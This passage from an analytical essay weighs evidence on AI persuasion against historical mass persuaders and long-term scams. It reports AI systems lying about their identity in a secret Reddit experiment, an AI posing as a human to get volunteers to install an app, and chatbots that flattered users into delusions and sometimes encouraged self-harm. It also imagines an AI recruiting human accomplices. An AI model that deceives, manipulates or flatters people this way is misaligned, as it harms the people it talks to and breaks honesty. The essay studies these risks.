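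They nevertheless concluded that a chatbot could be cheaper than advertising, at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter against $100. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, quotes nearly the same figures as a sign that persuasion is now cheap, at least in theory. The comparison depends almost entirely on the original researchers' assumption that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect in real life, while an ad would keep only 1% of its effect in a survey. The 12 experts they asked about ads gave estimates from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%.

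If an unskippable YouTube ad keeps 14% of a 5-point effect, the median answer, it persuades 0.7% of viewers. At about 5 cents per viewing, that costs about $7 per person persuaded. The same reduction would raise the chatbot's cost to between $340 and $530. The chatbot's effect may shrink less, because people who choose to talk to it are at least attentive. But even at full effect the chatbot would cost at least $48 per person persuaded, so it is cheaper than the ad only if the ad keeps no more than about 2% of its effect. The word "voter" also overstates the result, because the 5 points measure opinions on college fees, and few people choose a candidate on that basis.

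### Reach times engagement times effect

The number of people a campaign persuades is roughly

people reached × share who engage × effect on those who engage.

The table applies this to a million people. It uses the 5-point lasting effect for every conversation, which is probably too high for people who have already heard a lot about the candidates.

| How the message arrives | Share who engage | Lasting effect | People persuaded per million |
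|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign text with a chatbot behind it | 1.7% | 5 points | 850 |
| Online ad offering $1 for a chat | 0.9% | 5 points | 440 |
| Unskippable video ad, if 1% of its effect survives | 100% | 0.05 points | 500 |
| The same ad, if 14% survives | 100% | 0.7 points | 7,000 |
| Slanted chatbot that people already ask about candidates | 15% | 5 points | 7,500 |

The 15% is the share of people who said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, from a May 2026 poll in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). Far more planned to rely on news articles (68%) or on friends, family and colleagues (62%). Nobody has shown that a major chatbot was slanted towards a candidate in this way, so the last row describes a possibility.

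If a laboratory doubled its model's persuasiveness, the texting campaign would persuade 1,700 people per million instead of 850. It would still do much worse than a slanted chatbot using the original model, because the chatbot's users start the conversation themselves. This is the main reason to doubt that a shortage of attention will always limit AI persuasion. Campaigns struggle to get people to open a conversation, but the companies that run popular chatbots already had an estimated 121 million daily users combined in March 2025.

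Campaigns have noticed this too. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes research which found that chatbots asked about the Georgia Senate race kept returning to Jon Ossoff's website because its policy pages were detailed and clearly labelled. A campaign that can't get voters to use its own chatbot can still try to influence what they hear from the chatbots they do use.

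### The secret experiment on Reddit

One experiment took place on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, so it avoided both paid volunteers and unwanted texts. Anyone who changes the poster's mind, even partly, gets a symbol called a delta. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in these discussions. Their short draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes the results.

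The researchers randomly assigned 1,061 posts to three kinds of AI reply. One used only the post. A second also used the poster's likely age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The third came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, another model picked a winner in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

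The results cover the 478 posts that nobody later deleted. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17%, and replies from the specially trained model 9%, compared with about 3% for ordinary users' comments. The personalised replies did better than 98% of the forum's most experienced persuaders. The small gap between personalised and generic replies also fits the laboratory finding that personal details add little to persuasion.

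These rates are less impressive than they look, because people post on the forum when they are willing to hear the other side, and a delta can mean that they conceded one point while keeping the rest of their opinion. More than half of the posts also dropped out of the analysis, and it isn't clear how that affected the result. Still, the forum's users weren't paid and didn't know there was an experiment, and the AI's replies had to compete with every other reply on the page. The experiment is good evidence that the AI's advantage doesn't depend on a laboratory setting, but it didn't test whether AI can win the attention of people who aren't looking for an argument.

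In some of the comments, the AI lied about who it was. Linch lists an AI that posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and a third as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to the draft, a researcher had reviewed every comment to keep out anything harmful or unethical.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The moderators objected that the researchers had experimented on people without consent, broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, and profiled users from their post histories. The instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The draft says the university's ethics committee approved the study. But the university later said that the committee had called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to follow the platform's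 rules, and that this advice was not binding.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, so nobody outside the group has been able to check the data. Linch thinks the deception makes the result more realistic, since anyone using AI to manipulate people for harmful ends would also lie. That is a fair point, but because of the deception, nobody can tell how much of the success came from good arguments rather than invented life stories.

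### What the influence operations achieved

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert operations that used ChatGPT, including some from Russia, China and Iran. It rates them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for a campaign that provokes a government response or a call for violence. As Tadepalli points out, none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because hardly anyone else was replying. The scores were low even though governments that spread propaganda through fake accounts don't need an ethics committee's approval and so might be expected to get the most out of AI.

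Later reports are similar. In October 2024, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 20 operations that year and had seen no sign that AI helped any of them build a large audience. In June 2025, it described a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write posts, replies to those posts, and an internal performance review of the people running it.

OpenAI may see little of what influence campaigns do. It can report only on people who use its products and get caught, and careless operators are more likely to get caught. A report from February 2026 describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user later came back with a status report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools.

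### What the missing evidence can tell us

Tadepalli argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies have had superhuman persuasion available and still have no visible results from it, the experiments must be misleading. Participants in a study have already agreed to read long messages full of information, and they tend to trust the AI, whereas a canvasser first has to get a householder to listen. Simon agrees that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and argues that such bottlenecks will limit AI's influence, including its power to do good, for the foreseeable future.

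Tadepalli's favourite evidence, the polls, is weaker than it looks. Tadepalli argues that if AI ads had won over voters late in the campaign, the Republicans should have beaten their polls, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But if a party texted every voter in a state, 1.7% replied, and support for the party among them rose by 5 points, it would gain 0.085 percentage points overall, too little to detect given a four-point polling error. The polls would also already include anyone the ads had won over earlier in the year. And the $187 million was less than 2% of the $10.8 billion that AdImpact, a firm that tracks advertising, had projected for the whole election cycle. Without the ads, the Republicans might have lost by slightly more or slightly less. Nobody can tell which from the result, because inflation, the candidates and who turned out to vote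 also affected it.

So the result is consistent both with AI that persuades nobody and with AI that is very persuasive to the few people who talk to it. But it rules out AI that swings whole electorates through texts and videos, which some people had feared.

Tadepalli cites the hundreds of fake online accounts that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found arguing for Nvidia's right to sell chips to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind. That may well be right about those accounts, but people judge from the fakes they recognise, and a fake account that persuades people probably doesn't look fake. ChangeMyView users argued with the Zurich accounts for four months, and according to the draft, none of them raised the suspicion that an AI was writing the comments. The forum found out only because the researchers confessed, which a propagandist wouldn't have done.

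This objection also has a limit, because it could explain away any lack of evidence. A covert campaign might hide its accounts, but it would have trouble hiding a large, unexplained change in what a country believes. The more powerful someone thinks AI persuasion already is, the harder it is to explain why nobody has noticed such a change.

Linch, writing for Forethought in October 2026, weighs the experiments against the lack of visible results and puts current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion. This rating is compatible with the experiments in which AI beat champion debaters, because it covers a much broader skill that includes attracting attention, building relationships and inventing new ideologies. Linch gives the impression of small real-world effects more weight than the experiments, with moderate uncertainty. That seems right for elections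 in 2026, but the same rating shouldn't be applied to conversations that have already started, where the experiments are the better guide.

The attention bottleneck is also different from the low bandwidth of language. A voter who deletes a text message after four words receives almost nothing because they chose to stop reading, even though the channel could have carried much more. This protection therefore disappears once someone decides to pay attention.

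Low response rates protect elections much better than they protect against a persuader who needs only a few people. A campaign that texts 1.1 million people and hears back from 10,000 has mostly wasted its money. An AI looking for accomplices that got the same response would have 10,000 people willing to write back to a machine, and if it could persuade one in a thousand of them to help, it would have ten accomplices.

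## How much did history's most effective mass persuaders achieve?

It is hard to get people to listen to campaign chatbots, but some human persuaders have had enormous audiences. In the 1930s, about 30 million Americans a week listened to Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest with a radio programme. Adolf Hitler made 455 public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, before crowds totalling at least 4.5 million. Since these speakers had no trouble getting attention, their results are good evidence of how far people can be persuaded once they are listening.

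### The persuasion rate

It is hard to compare such cases by counting votes, because some messages reach nearly everyone and others hardly anyone. Economists therefore use the persuasion rate, which is the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, whom it changed. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, calculate it as

f = (y_T − y_C) ÷ (e_T − e_C) ÷ (1 − y_0).

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups who took the action the message promoted, e_T and e_C are the shares who received the message, and y_0 is the share who would have taken the action without any message.

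In their example, letters urging people to vote raise turnout by only one percentage point. Suppose 10% of the treatment group got a letter, and 80% would have voted anyway. Then only 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the group both got a letter and needed persuading. A one-point rise means the letters persuaded half of these people, a persuasion rate of 50%. If everyone had got a letter and nobody would otherwise have voted, the same rise would mean a persuasion rate of 1%.

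A small error in estimating how many people received a message can change this measure a great deal, and *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual calculation often overstates the true rate. The measure is also a net figure, so people the message puts off cancel out some of those it wins over.

A high persuasion rate doesn't require a gifted speaker either, if the request is small. In New Haven in 1998, canvassers who asked people at their doors to vote had a persuasion rate of 15.6%. Mailed cards with the same content had a rate of 1%. When fundraisers went door to door for a university in North Carolina, about 30% of the households that opened the door gave money.

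### Fox News and Father Coughlin

Between 1996 and 2000, cable companies added Fox News, a conservative television channel, in some American towns but not others, for reasons that mostly had little to do with local politics. *The Fox News effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared the two groups of towns to measure the channel's effect on votes. The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that got the channel than in towns that did not.

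DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide because surveys gave different figures for how many people watched. DellaVigna and Gentzkow use 11.6%, while *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, a later chapter by DellaVigna and Kaplan, has a baseline estimate of 4% to 8%. These estimates suggest that the channel persuaded perhaps one in ten of the viewers who weren't already Republicans, over as much as four years.

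Coughlin seems to have done better. He supported Franklin Roosevelt in 1932 but was attacking him on air by 1936. In *Media, pulpit, and populist persuasion*, Tianyi Wang compared places with good and bad reception of Coughlin's broadcasts. Hills block radio signals, so some of the difference in reception had nothing to do with local politics. Wang found that an increase of one standard deviation in exposure cut Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by about two percentage points. The effect was larger among Catholics and persisted after the broadcasts ended.

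In an interview with the American Economic Association, Wang put Coughlin's persuasion rate at about 28%, compared with 6% to 20% for news media in most other studies. Coughlin's change of sides may have helped, because a former ally's criticism is hard to dismiss as partisan. Similarly, DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a study in which newspaper endorsements influenced readers only when a paper backed a candidate it wasn't expected to support.

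| Message | How researchers isolated its effect | Change in vote share or turnout | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassers asking people to vote, 1998 | Random choice of households | 2.4 points | 15.6% |
| Fox News, 2000 | Towns with and without the channel | 0.4 to 0.7 points | 11.6% (range 3% to 28%) |
| NTV, an independent Russian channel, 1999 | Areas with and without the channel | 2.2 points | 10.2% |
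| Free *Washington Post* subscriptions, 2005 | Random choice of households | 11.2 points | 20% |
| Coughlin, 1936 | Differences in radio reception | 2 points per standard deviation of exposure | 28% |

Even at a rate of 28%, Coughlin had little control over the election result. If 23% of voters listened to him (roughly 30 million people as a share of all Americans at the time) and he turned 28% of the Roosevelt supporters among them, Roosevelt would have lost about 4 percentage points. Roosevelt won 61% of the vote and carried all but two states. Coughlin had also promised to deliver nine million votes for a third-party candidate, William Lemke, who got fewer than 900,000. Coughlin apparently turned some listeners against Roosevelt but didn't persuade many of them to support Lemke.

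### Hitler's speeches and Nazi radio

The Nazi party's share of the vote rose from less than 3% in 1928 to more than 37% in July 1932, while Hitler was touring the country giving speeches. Many people have concluded that the speeches caused the rise. Selb and Munzert (2018) tested this in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* by working out where he spoke and how the vote changed there.

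Hitler chose where to speak, so simply comparing the counties he visited with those he didn't would mislead. Selb and Munzert first estimated how likely he was to visit each county, based on factors such as the size of its electorate, its distance from an airfield and whether he had been there before. They then matched the counties he visited with unvisited counties that had been about equally likely to get a visit, and compared how the Nazi vote changed between elections.

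Most of the estimated effects were within one percentage point of zero, and hardly any were statistically significant. Between 1930 and July 1932, when the party made its biggest gains, the estimate was slightly negative. Repeated visits and bigger crowds made no clear difference.

The exception was the second round of the presidential election in April 1932. The government had limited the campaign to six days, and the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, was 84 and didn't campaign. Hitler hired a plane and made 21 appearances. According to IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't The Deciding Factor In Nazi Party Rise*, the appearances gained him one to two points in the areas where he held rallies, but he still lost the election.

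This is good evidence that the speeches don't explain the Nazis' rise, but weaker evidence about how the speeches affected the people who heard them. Suppose 10% of a county's voters went to a rally, a third of them already supported the Nazis, and Hitler won over one in ten of the rest. His persuasion rate would be about the same as Fox News's, but the county's Nazi vote would rise by only 0.1 × 0.67 × 0.1, or about 0.7 percentage points. Selb and Munzert could easily have missed an effect of that size. Their method also can't detect effects a speech had on the whole country at once, though they think these were small because most newspapers were local and the public media were hostile to Hitler.

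Radio reached far more people than the rallies did, and until 1933 the Nazis had almost no access to it. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena and colleagues used differences in signal strength to study radio's effects. While the democratic government controlled political broadcasts, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with better reception. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and his party took over the radio. By the election on 5 March, better reception meant more Nazi votes.

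That reversal took five weeks. It suggests that control of the channel mattered more than any one speaker's talent, since radio had worked against Hitler throughout his years as Germany's most famous orator. But by March the Nazis also controlled the police and were arresting and beating their opponents. Comparing places with good and bad reception removes the effect of violence that was equally common in both, but a broadcast may be more persuasive when listeners know that the people behind it have just taken power.

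Adena and colleagues also found that later antisemitic broadcasts led to more antisemitic acts, including denunciations of Jews, in places with a long history of antisemitism, but had the opposite effect where antisemitism had historically been weak.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda organised the murder of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority in about 100 days. Politicians and businessmen close to the extremists had set up a radio station, RTLM, the year before. Its broadcasts called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them. An international court later convicted its founders of genocide. The case matters here because the station urged ordinary people to commit an act this extreme, often against their neighbours.

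In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much the radio station RTLM contributed to violence in the Rwandan genocide. Because of Rwanda's hills, one village can have good reception while the next has almost none. Comparing villages within the same district, he found that full coverage raised the number of people later prosecuted for violence by 62% to 69%. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide, or 10% of the total, to the station.

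The station's influence on the militias was mostly indirect. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that it added about 6,000 militia members in villages within its range, and 16,000 more through its effect on neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the broadcasts won over a few influential local men, who then recruited others door to door. A capable AI might likewise persuade more people by working through a few human leaders than by addressing everyone.

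He checked the result in several ways. The state station, Radio Rwanda, broadcast much less extreme material, and villages with good reception of it had no more violence than others. In a separate household survey, women in villages that could hear RTLM were more likely to have lost children, particularly sons.

Scott Straus, a political scientist who interviewed perpetrators, is more sceptical. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus points out that fewer than 10% of Rwandans owned a radio, that RTLM probably couldn't reach large parts of the country where killing took place, and that violence generally did not start first in the areas most likely to receive it. The court listed only about ten cases in which the station named people or places that killers then attacked. Straus nevertheless concludes that the station had a "marginal but real impact".

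The evidence on timing has since changed. Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024), in *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*, used new data on the station's coverage and found that violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas the station reached.

Another critic, Gordon Danning, objects that being able to receive a station is different from listening to it. Rwandans often listened in groups, so most of a village might hear a signal that reached only a fifth of its area. Danning also reports, in FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, that removing radio reception from Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model barely changes how well it predicts where violence occurred.

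Neither point refutes the estimate. Random errors in measuring who listened would normally make the station's direct effect look smaller than it was, though Yanagizawa-Drott acknowledges that they could exaggerate its effect on neighbouring villages. If the station was responsible for only a tenth of the violence, a model could predict the violence nearly as well without including the station. Danning's test shows that the station was not the main cause of the violence, but Yanagizawa-Drott never claimed that it was.

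On either account, roughly 90% of the killers would have taken part without the station. The other 10% were responding to more than rhetoric. Broadcasters told listeners that the government wanted Tutsis dead, that nobody would punish the killers and that they could take their victims' property. This gave anyone deciding whether to join in accurate information about the rewards and risks.

### Days, months and years of influence

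A persuader using radio and rallies reaches each listener for a few hours a week at most. Some groups have had sole access to people for much longer and asked far more of them.

In the 1970s many people believed that the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies, brainwashed recruits at its residential workshops. The sociologist Eileen Barker investigated this in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). Earlier accounts had mostly come from people who joined, so Barker also counted those who didn't. Of about 1,000 people who attended a workshop in the London area in 1979, roughly 90% had no further involvement. About 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later.

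These guests had already accepted an invitation to spend a weekend with a religious group, so 4% would be far too high an estimate for Londoners in general. But full-time membership could mean giving up a career and letting the church choose a spouse, so persuading even 4% of the guests to join was a considerable achievement.

Prison camps gave persuaders still more control. During the Korean War, Chinese officers held thousands of Americans for up to three years and made many of them attend political lectures. They controlled the prisoners' food and letters, and separated the prisoners from their leaders. When the war ended, about 3,700 Americans went home and 21, or around 0.6%, refused. Some of the 21 had informed on other prisoners and feared punishment at home, and most eventually left China.

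Many more prisoners had cooperated in smaller ways. Dozens of captured airmen confessed to dropping germ bombs, then retracted their confessions once they were free. Force and isolation got people to say things but rarely changed what they believed.

In the camps run by the Americans and their allies, about 14,000 of the 21,000 Chinese prisoners refused to return to communist China, and most went to Taiwan. This reflects the prisoners' circumstances, not a hundredfold advantage in persuasion. Many had fought for the Chinese Nationalists before the communists conscripted them, Taiwan offered them somewhere to go, and anti-communist prisoners beat or killed some of those who wanted to go home.

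The most extreme outcome occurred at Jonestown, a settlement in the jungle of Guyana founded by the American preacher Jim Jones. On 18 November 1978, after his gunmen had murdered a visiting US congressman and four others, Jones told his followers to drink poison. More than 900 people died there, about a third of them children. In a recording of the final meeting, which lasts about 45 minutes, a woman named Christine Miller argues that the children deserve to live, and the crowd shouts her down.

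A 45-minute speech alone does not explain the 900 deaths at Jonestown. Adults poisoned the children, who had no choice. Armed guards surrounded the meeting, and nobody knows how many adults drank willingly. Jones had held his followers' passports, worked them to exhaustion, played them his own voice over loudspeakers and rehearsed mass suicide with them. They were also the most committed members of his church, most of whose members had stayed in the United States.

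But Jonestown shows that some people can reach a point where they will kill their children and themselves because a leader tells them to. Jones started without guards or a jungle settlement. He first attracted followers largely by preaching and by offering them a racially integrated community, and over two decades they gave him the means to isolate and coerce them. Each step made the next one easier, so the isolation and coercion that explain the deaths were partly a result of persuasion.

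### Do propagandists change minds or follow them?

Mercier, who doubts that people are gullible, thinks propaganda mostly works when it suits what people already believe or want. On this view, a successful demagogue is good at finding out what those beliefs and wants are. Hitler hated Jews throughout his career, for example, but the Nazis played down their antisemitism in the campaigns of the early 1930s, when it wasn't winning them votes. After they took power, their propaganda did not make the public accept the murder of disabled people. Hitler officially halted the programme in 1941 after protests, although the killings continued in secret.

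Older research on elections supports this. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe studies from the 1940s and 1950s that followed American voters through presidential campaigns. Most voters became more convinced of what they already believed, and few changed sides. In 1960 the sociologist Joseph Klapper concluded that mass communication was more likely to reinforce opinions than to change them.

Mercier's explanation can be too convenient, because almost any successful message will turn out to match some opinion or interest of its audience. Adena and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring antisemitism from events long before the broadcasts, and their results support Mercier. The findings in Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth's *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (2015) are harder for him to explain. In surveys from 1996 and 2006, Germans who had grown up under the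 Nazis were two to three times as likely as the whole population to be committed antisemites. Indoctrination worked best in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914, as Mercier would expect. But children have few settled opinions for propaganda to match, and these people kept what they had learned for half a century after the regime fell.

Persuasion can have large effects even if most people resist it. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If Fox News raised his share by 0.4 points among only a tenth of the state's six million voters, it gave him 2,400 votes. In Rwanda, 51,000 additional perpetrators were a small share of the population but could kill a great many people.

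Researchers have a similar dispute about charismatic leaders. Selb and Munzert think people exaggerate the power of demagogues and overlook the conditions in which they succeed, such as mass unemployment, weak institutions and distrust of established parties. Wang, who found a large effect for Coughlin, warns that charismatic people who spread extreme messages through the media can be very destructive. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the leader's achievement. Hitler's speeches may have won few votes in the counties he visited, but he had gained control of the party through his speaking. In 1921 he was its main attraction, and when he threatened to leave, its committee gave him almost unlimited power to keep him. That decision changed history without anyone having to persuade the public, as did Hindenburg's in January 1933, when a few politicians persuaded him to make Hitler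 chancellor.

### Why this record is a lower bound

The best human persuaders show how much persuasion can achieve at a minimum, but more may be possible. Coughlin broadcast the same words to everyone and couldn't hear his listeners' replies. Hitler could be in only one place at a time. Neither could test a thousand versions of a speech or remember what each person in the audience had said last week. Such people are also rare, and few of them ever reach a mass audience, so only a small number of the possible combinations of speaker, message and audience have been tried. AI models have also beaten today's champion debaters, so those debaters had not reached the limit.

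The record is still useful because a machine would have to persuade the same kind of listeners. People who already know a lot are harder to persuade. NTV had its largest effect on Russians who knew least about politics, and advertisements for a new yogurt worked on households that had never tried it but had no clear effect on those that had. People also differ in how well they allow for a speaker's motives, which is part of epistemic vigilance. When stock analysts recommended companies their own employers did business with, large investors ignored the advice while small ones bought the shares.

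The record also suggests that low bandwidth did not limit these persuaders. Ten hours of talk at a weekend workshop, at 160 words a minute, comes to 96,000 words, almost 300 times as many as the slowed-down AI needed to shift opinions on a policy. The church still kept fewer than 4% of its guests, because it asked them to give up their whole way of life. The Chinese officers in Korea had up to three years with prisoners who could not walk out of the lectures.

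These persuaders may have been held back more by how little they knew about their listeners. Lecturers who addressed hundreds of prisoners at once knew little about most of them. A persuader who spent as long with each prisoner individually, and remembered everything the prisoner said, might have done better.

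## What can text do to one person over weeks or months?

Online fraudsters and chatbots talk to people one-on-one, sometimes for months, and can look back at everything each person has told them.

Bandwidth is a rate, so the total information a person receives grows with time. At Brysbaert's average reading speed of 238 words per minute, someone who spends an hour a day reading a chatbot's replies will read about 1.3 million words in 90 days (238 × 60 × 90). The AI that beat the champion debaters wrote about 1,760 words in a typical conversation, so that is as much text as about 730 of those conversations. At six bits per word, all of this text still carries less than a megabyte of information.

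In practice, the user spends part of the hour typing, so they read less but give the chatbot a lot of information. Someone who types 1,000 words a day will have typed a novel's worth of text in three months.

The effect of repeated conversations depends on how much each one adds and how much fades before the next. We can't just multiply the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations, because 730 conversations at 13.8 points each would move people by about 10,000 points on a 100-point scale. Suppose instead that each day's conversation adds one point and 5% of the accumulated effect fades overnight. The total then levels off at 1/0.05 = 20 points. If only 1% fades, the total reaches about 60 points by day 90 and is still rising. Single conversations lose most of their effect within months, but we can't infer much from that about someone who talks to the persuader every day.

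Researchers can't ethically spend three months trying to talk people out of their savings, but criminals have been doing it for years.

### How a stranger takes someone's savings

The most relevant fraud combines romance with investment. It is widely called "pig butchering" because the criminals fatten up the victim first, though many researchers avoid the name as dehumanising. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims of the fraud and 145 people from inside these operations, many of them trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to work as scammers.

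A pig butchering scam begins with a friendly message from a stranger. According to *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024), which draws partly on 2,570 confirmed victims' reports, the message usually arrives through social media, a dating app or another online platform. The scammer asks about the person's work, family and daily life. The answers show how much money the person has and how lonely or trusting they are. Scammers soon drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply.

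Over the following weeks or months, the messages become part of the victim's daily routine. The scammer shares an invented life story, takes a close interest in the victim's life, and only gradually mentions having made money investing.

The victim then puts a small amount into a trading platform that the criminals control, and watches it appear to grow. The FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, says some victims can withdraw a little, which builds trust and leads them to invest more. The scammer presses for larger and larger deposits. When the victim finally tries to take the money out, the scammer demands taxes and fees, then disappears.

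A victim who first tries the platform with a small sum is being careful, but the test doesn't expose the fraud because the criminals control its result. The rational judge didn't have this weakness, since she knew exactly how the prosecutor produced his evidence. The victim is also acting in line with their own values. Given what they believe, it looks sensible to move their savings to a platform that has already paid out, on the advice of someone who seems to love them.

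The scammers don't need to be gifted. Gangs train people with no experience, give them scripts and personas, and make each one manage dozens of conversations at once. *Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer, 2026) examines the manuals that guide this work for the psychological theories behind them. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people, where 87% of the staff made contact and built trust, and senior specialists took over to ask for money.

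This is not quite a test of text alone, because the victim also sees photographs and a professional-looking website, and sometimes has a brief video call with a faked face. But most of the trust comes from typed messages, and their low bandwidth evidently doesn't prevent that trust from forming.

### How much people lose, and how many give way

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 61,559 complaints of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, with losses of $7.2 billion, up 25% from 2024. The average loss was about $117,000 per complaint, and about $202,000 among people aged 60 or over. Just over half of the victims who gave their age were under 50. Another 23,159 people reported romance or similar confidence fraud, with losses of $929 million.

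Some of the investment victims were drawn in by an advertisement or a fake investors' group, without any romance, so these totals don't measure the effect of intimate conversation alone. They also leave out victims who never filed a complaint.

Outsiders don't know how many people the gangs approach, so they can't calculate what share fall for the scam. The nearest published figure is for impostor scams, a related kind of fraud. Quartz (2026) reports that about a million people complained to the FTC about impostor scams in 2025, and roughly four in five had lost no money. But that figure includes only people who recognised a scam and reported it, and many impostor scams are over within an hour.

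The United States has about 265 million adults, so 61,559 complaints is about one for every 4,300 adults. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of people who experienced consumer fraud complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau. At that rate, there would have been about 1.3 million victims in a year, or one adult in 200. People who lose their savings probably complain more often than people who lose $40 on a fake handbag, so the true number of victims is probably between 61,559 and 1.3 million.

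Even if one in 200 adults falls for this fraud each year, most don't. But many of them may have received only a stray text, so avoiding the fraud doesn't show that they could resist three months of affectionate messages.

Victims can still change course if someone else reaches them in time. The FBI runs a programme that looks for people caught up in these scams and warns them. It estimates that this has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024. But some victims lose money again to criminals who offer to recover what they have lost. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about such recovery scams involving cryptocurrency in 2025.

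### When an AI does the talking

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues also asked insiders about AI. All 34 people they asked said they used it in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper.

Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long experiment to find out whether an AI could build the same trust. They told 22 volunteers that they would get to know two people by text, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person with six hours of training, and the other was an AI posing as a person. Both followed a plan based on real scams, but without the romance. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

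The volunteers trusted the AI more than the human partner and sent it most of their messages. When they learned it was an AI, one said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." About 46% installed the app that the AI recommended, while 18% installed the one that the human recommended.

With 22 people, those percentages are 10 installations for the AI and 4 for the human. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the same people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, chance alone would produce a gap this lopsided about 3% of the time. If none of them did, the figure would be 18%. The AI and the humans also recommended different apps, and the humans were university staff, not experienced criminals. Most importantly, installing a free app is very different from handing over a pension. The experiment shows that an AI can keep up a false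 friendship for a week, which a fraudster would need to do, but not that it can get anyone to hand over money.

Gressel and colleagues also ran 250 simulated romance-scam conversations through three companies' content filters. The filters flagged some, but only because they misclassified innocent remarks. Asking how someone's day went is harmless by itself. The harm comes from the whole sequence, so a victim who judges each message as it arrives has the same difficulty detecting the scam.

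In 2025, people who reported fraud to the FBI mentioned AI in cases with total losses of $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of that, and romance and confidence fraud for only $19 million. These figures are probably too low, because they depend on victims noticing the AI.

### Delusions that grow in conversation

In the worst chatbot cases, no criminal was involved and the chatbot wasn't trying to achieve anything in particular.

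In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. He later gave The New York Times the transcript and said he had spent most of the next three weeks in the conversation. He came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the codes protecting the internet, and he wrote to government agencies to warn them. Over those 21 days he typed about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million, which is most of the 90-day total above.

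Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether his discovery was real, and it kept reassuring him that it was. He stopped believing it when he described the discovery to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false. He had no history of mental illness, although a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript thought they showed signs of a manic episode.

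Brooks later helped researchers find other people with similar experiences. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the chat logs of 19 users who had suffered psychological harm. The logs contained 391,562 messages, or about 20,600 per person, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. An AI model labelled each message for 28 features, such as whether the chatbot claimed to have feelings. Its labels matched the majority view of human raters in 78% of 560 checks.

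The chatbots flattered the users or endorsed their ideas in more than 70% of their messages. In 37.5%, they said the user or the user's ideas had great significance, and in 21% they presented themselves as sentient. The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages. Around half of the users developed baseless scientific theories, such as theories of faster-than-light travel. After a message from either side that expressed romantic interest, the conversation typically went on for more than twice as long as it did after other messages.

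Moore and colleagues also looked at how the chatbots responded to people in crisis. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56% of the time, and encouraged or enabled self-harm about 10% of the time. When users talked of violence against others, the chatbots discouraged it only 17% of the time. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 17% and 33%. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

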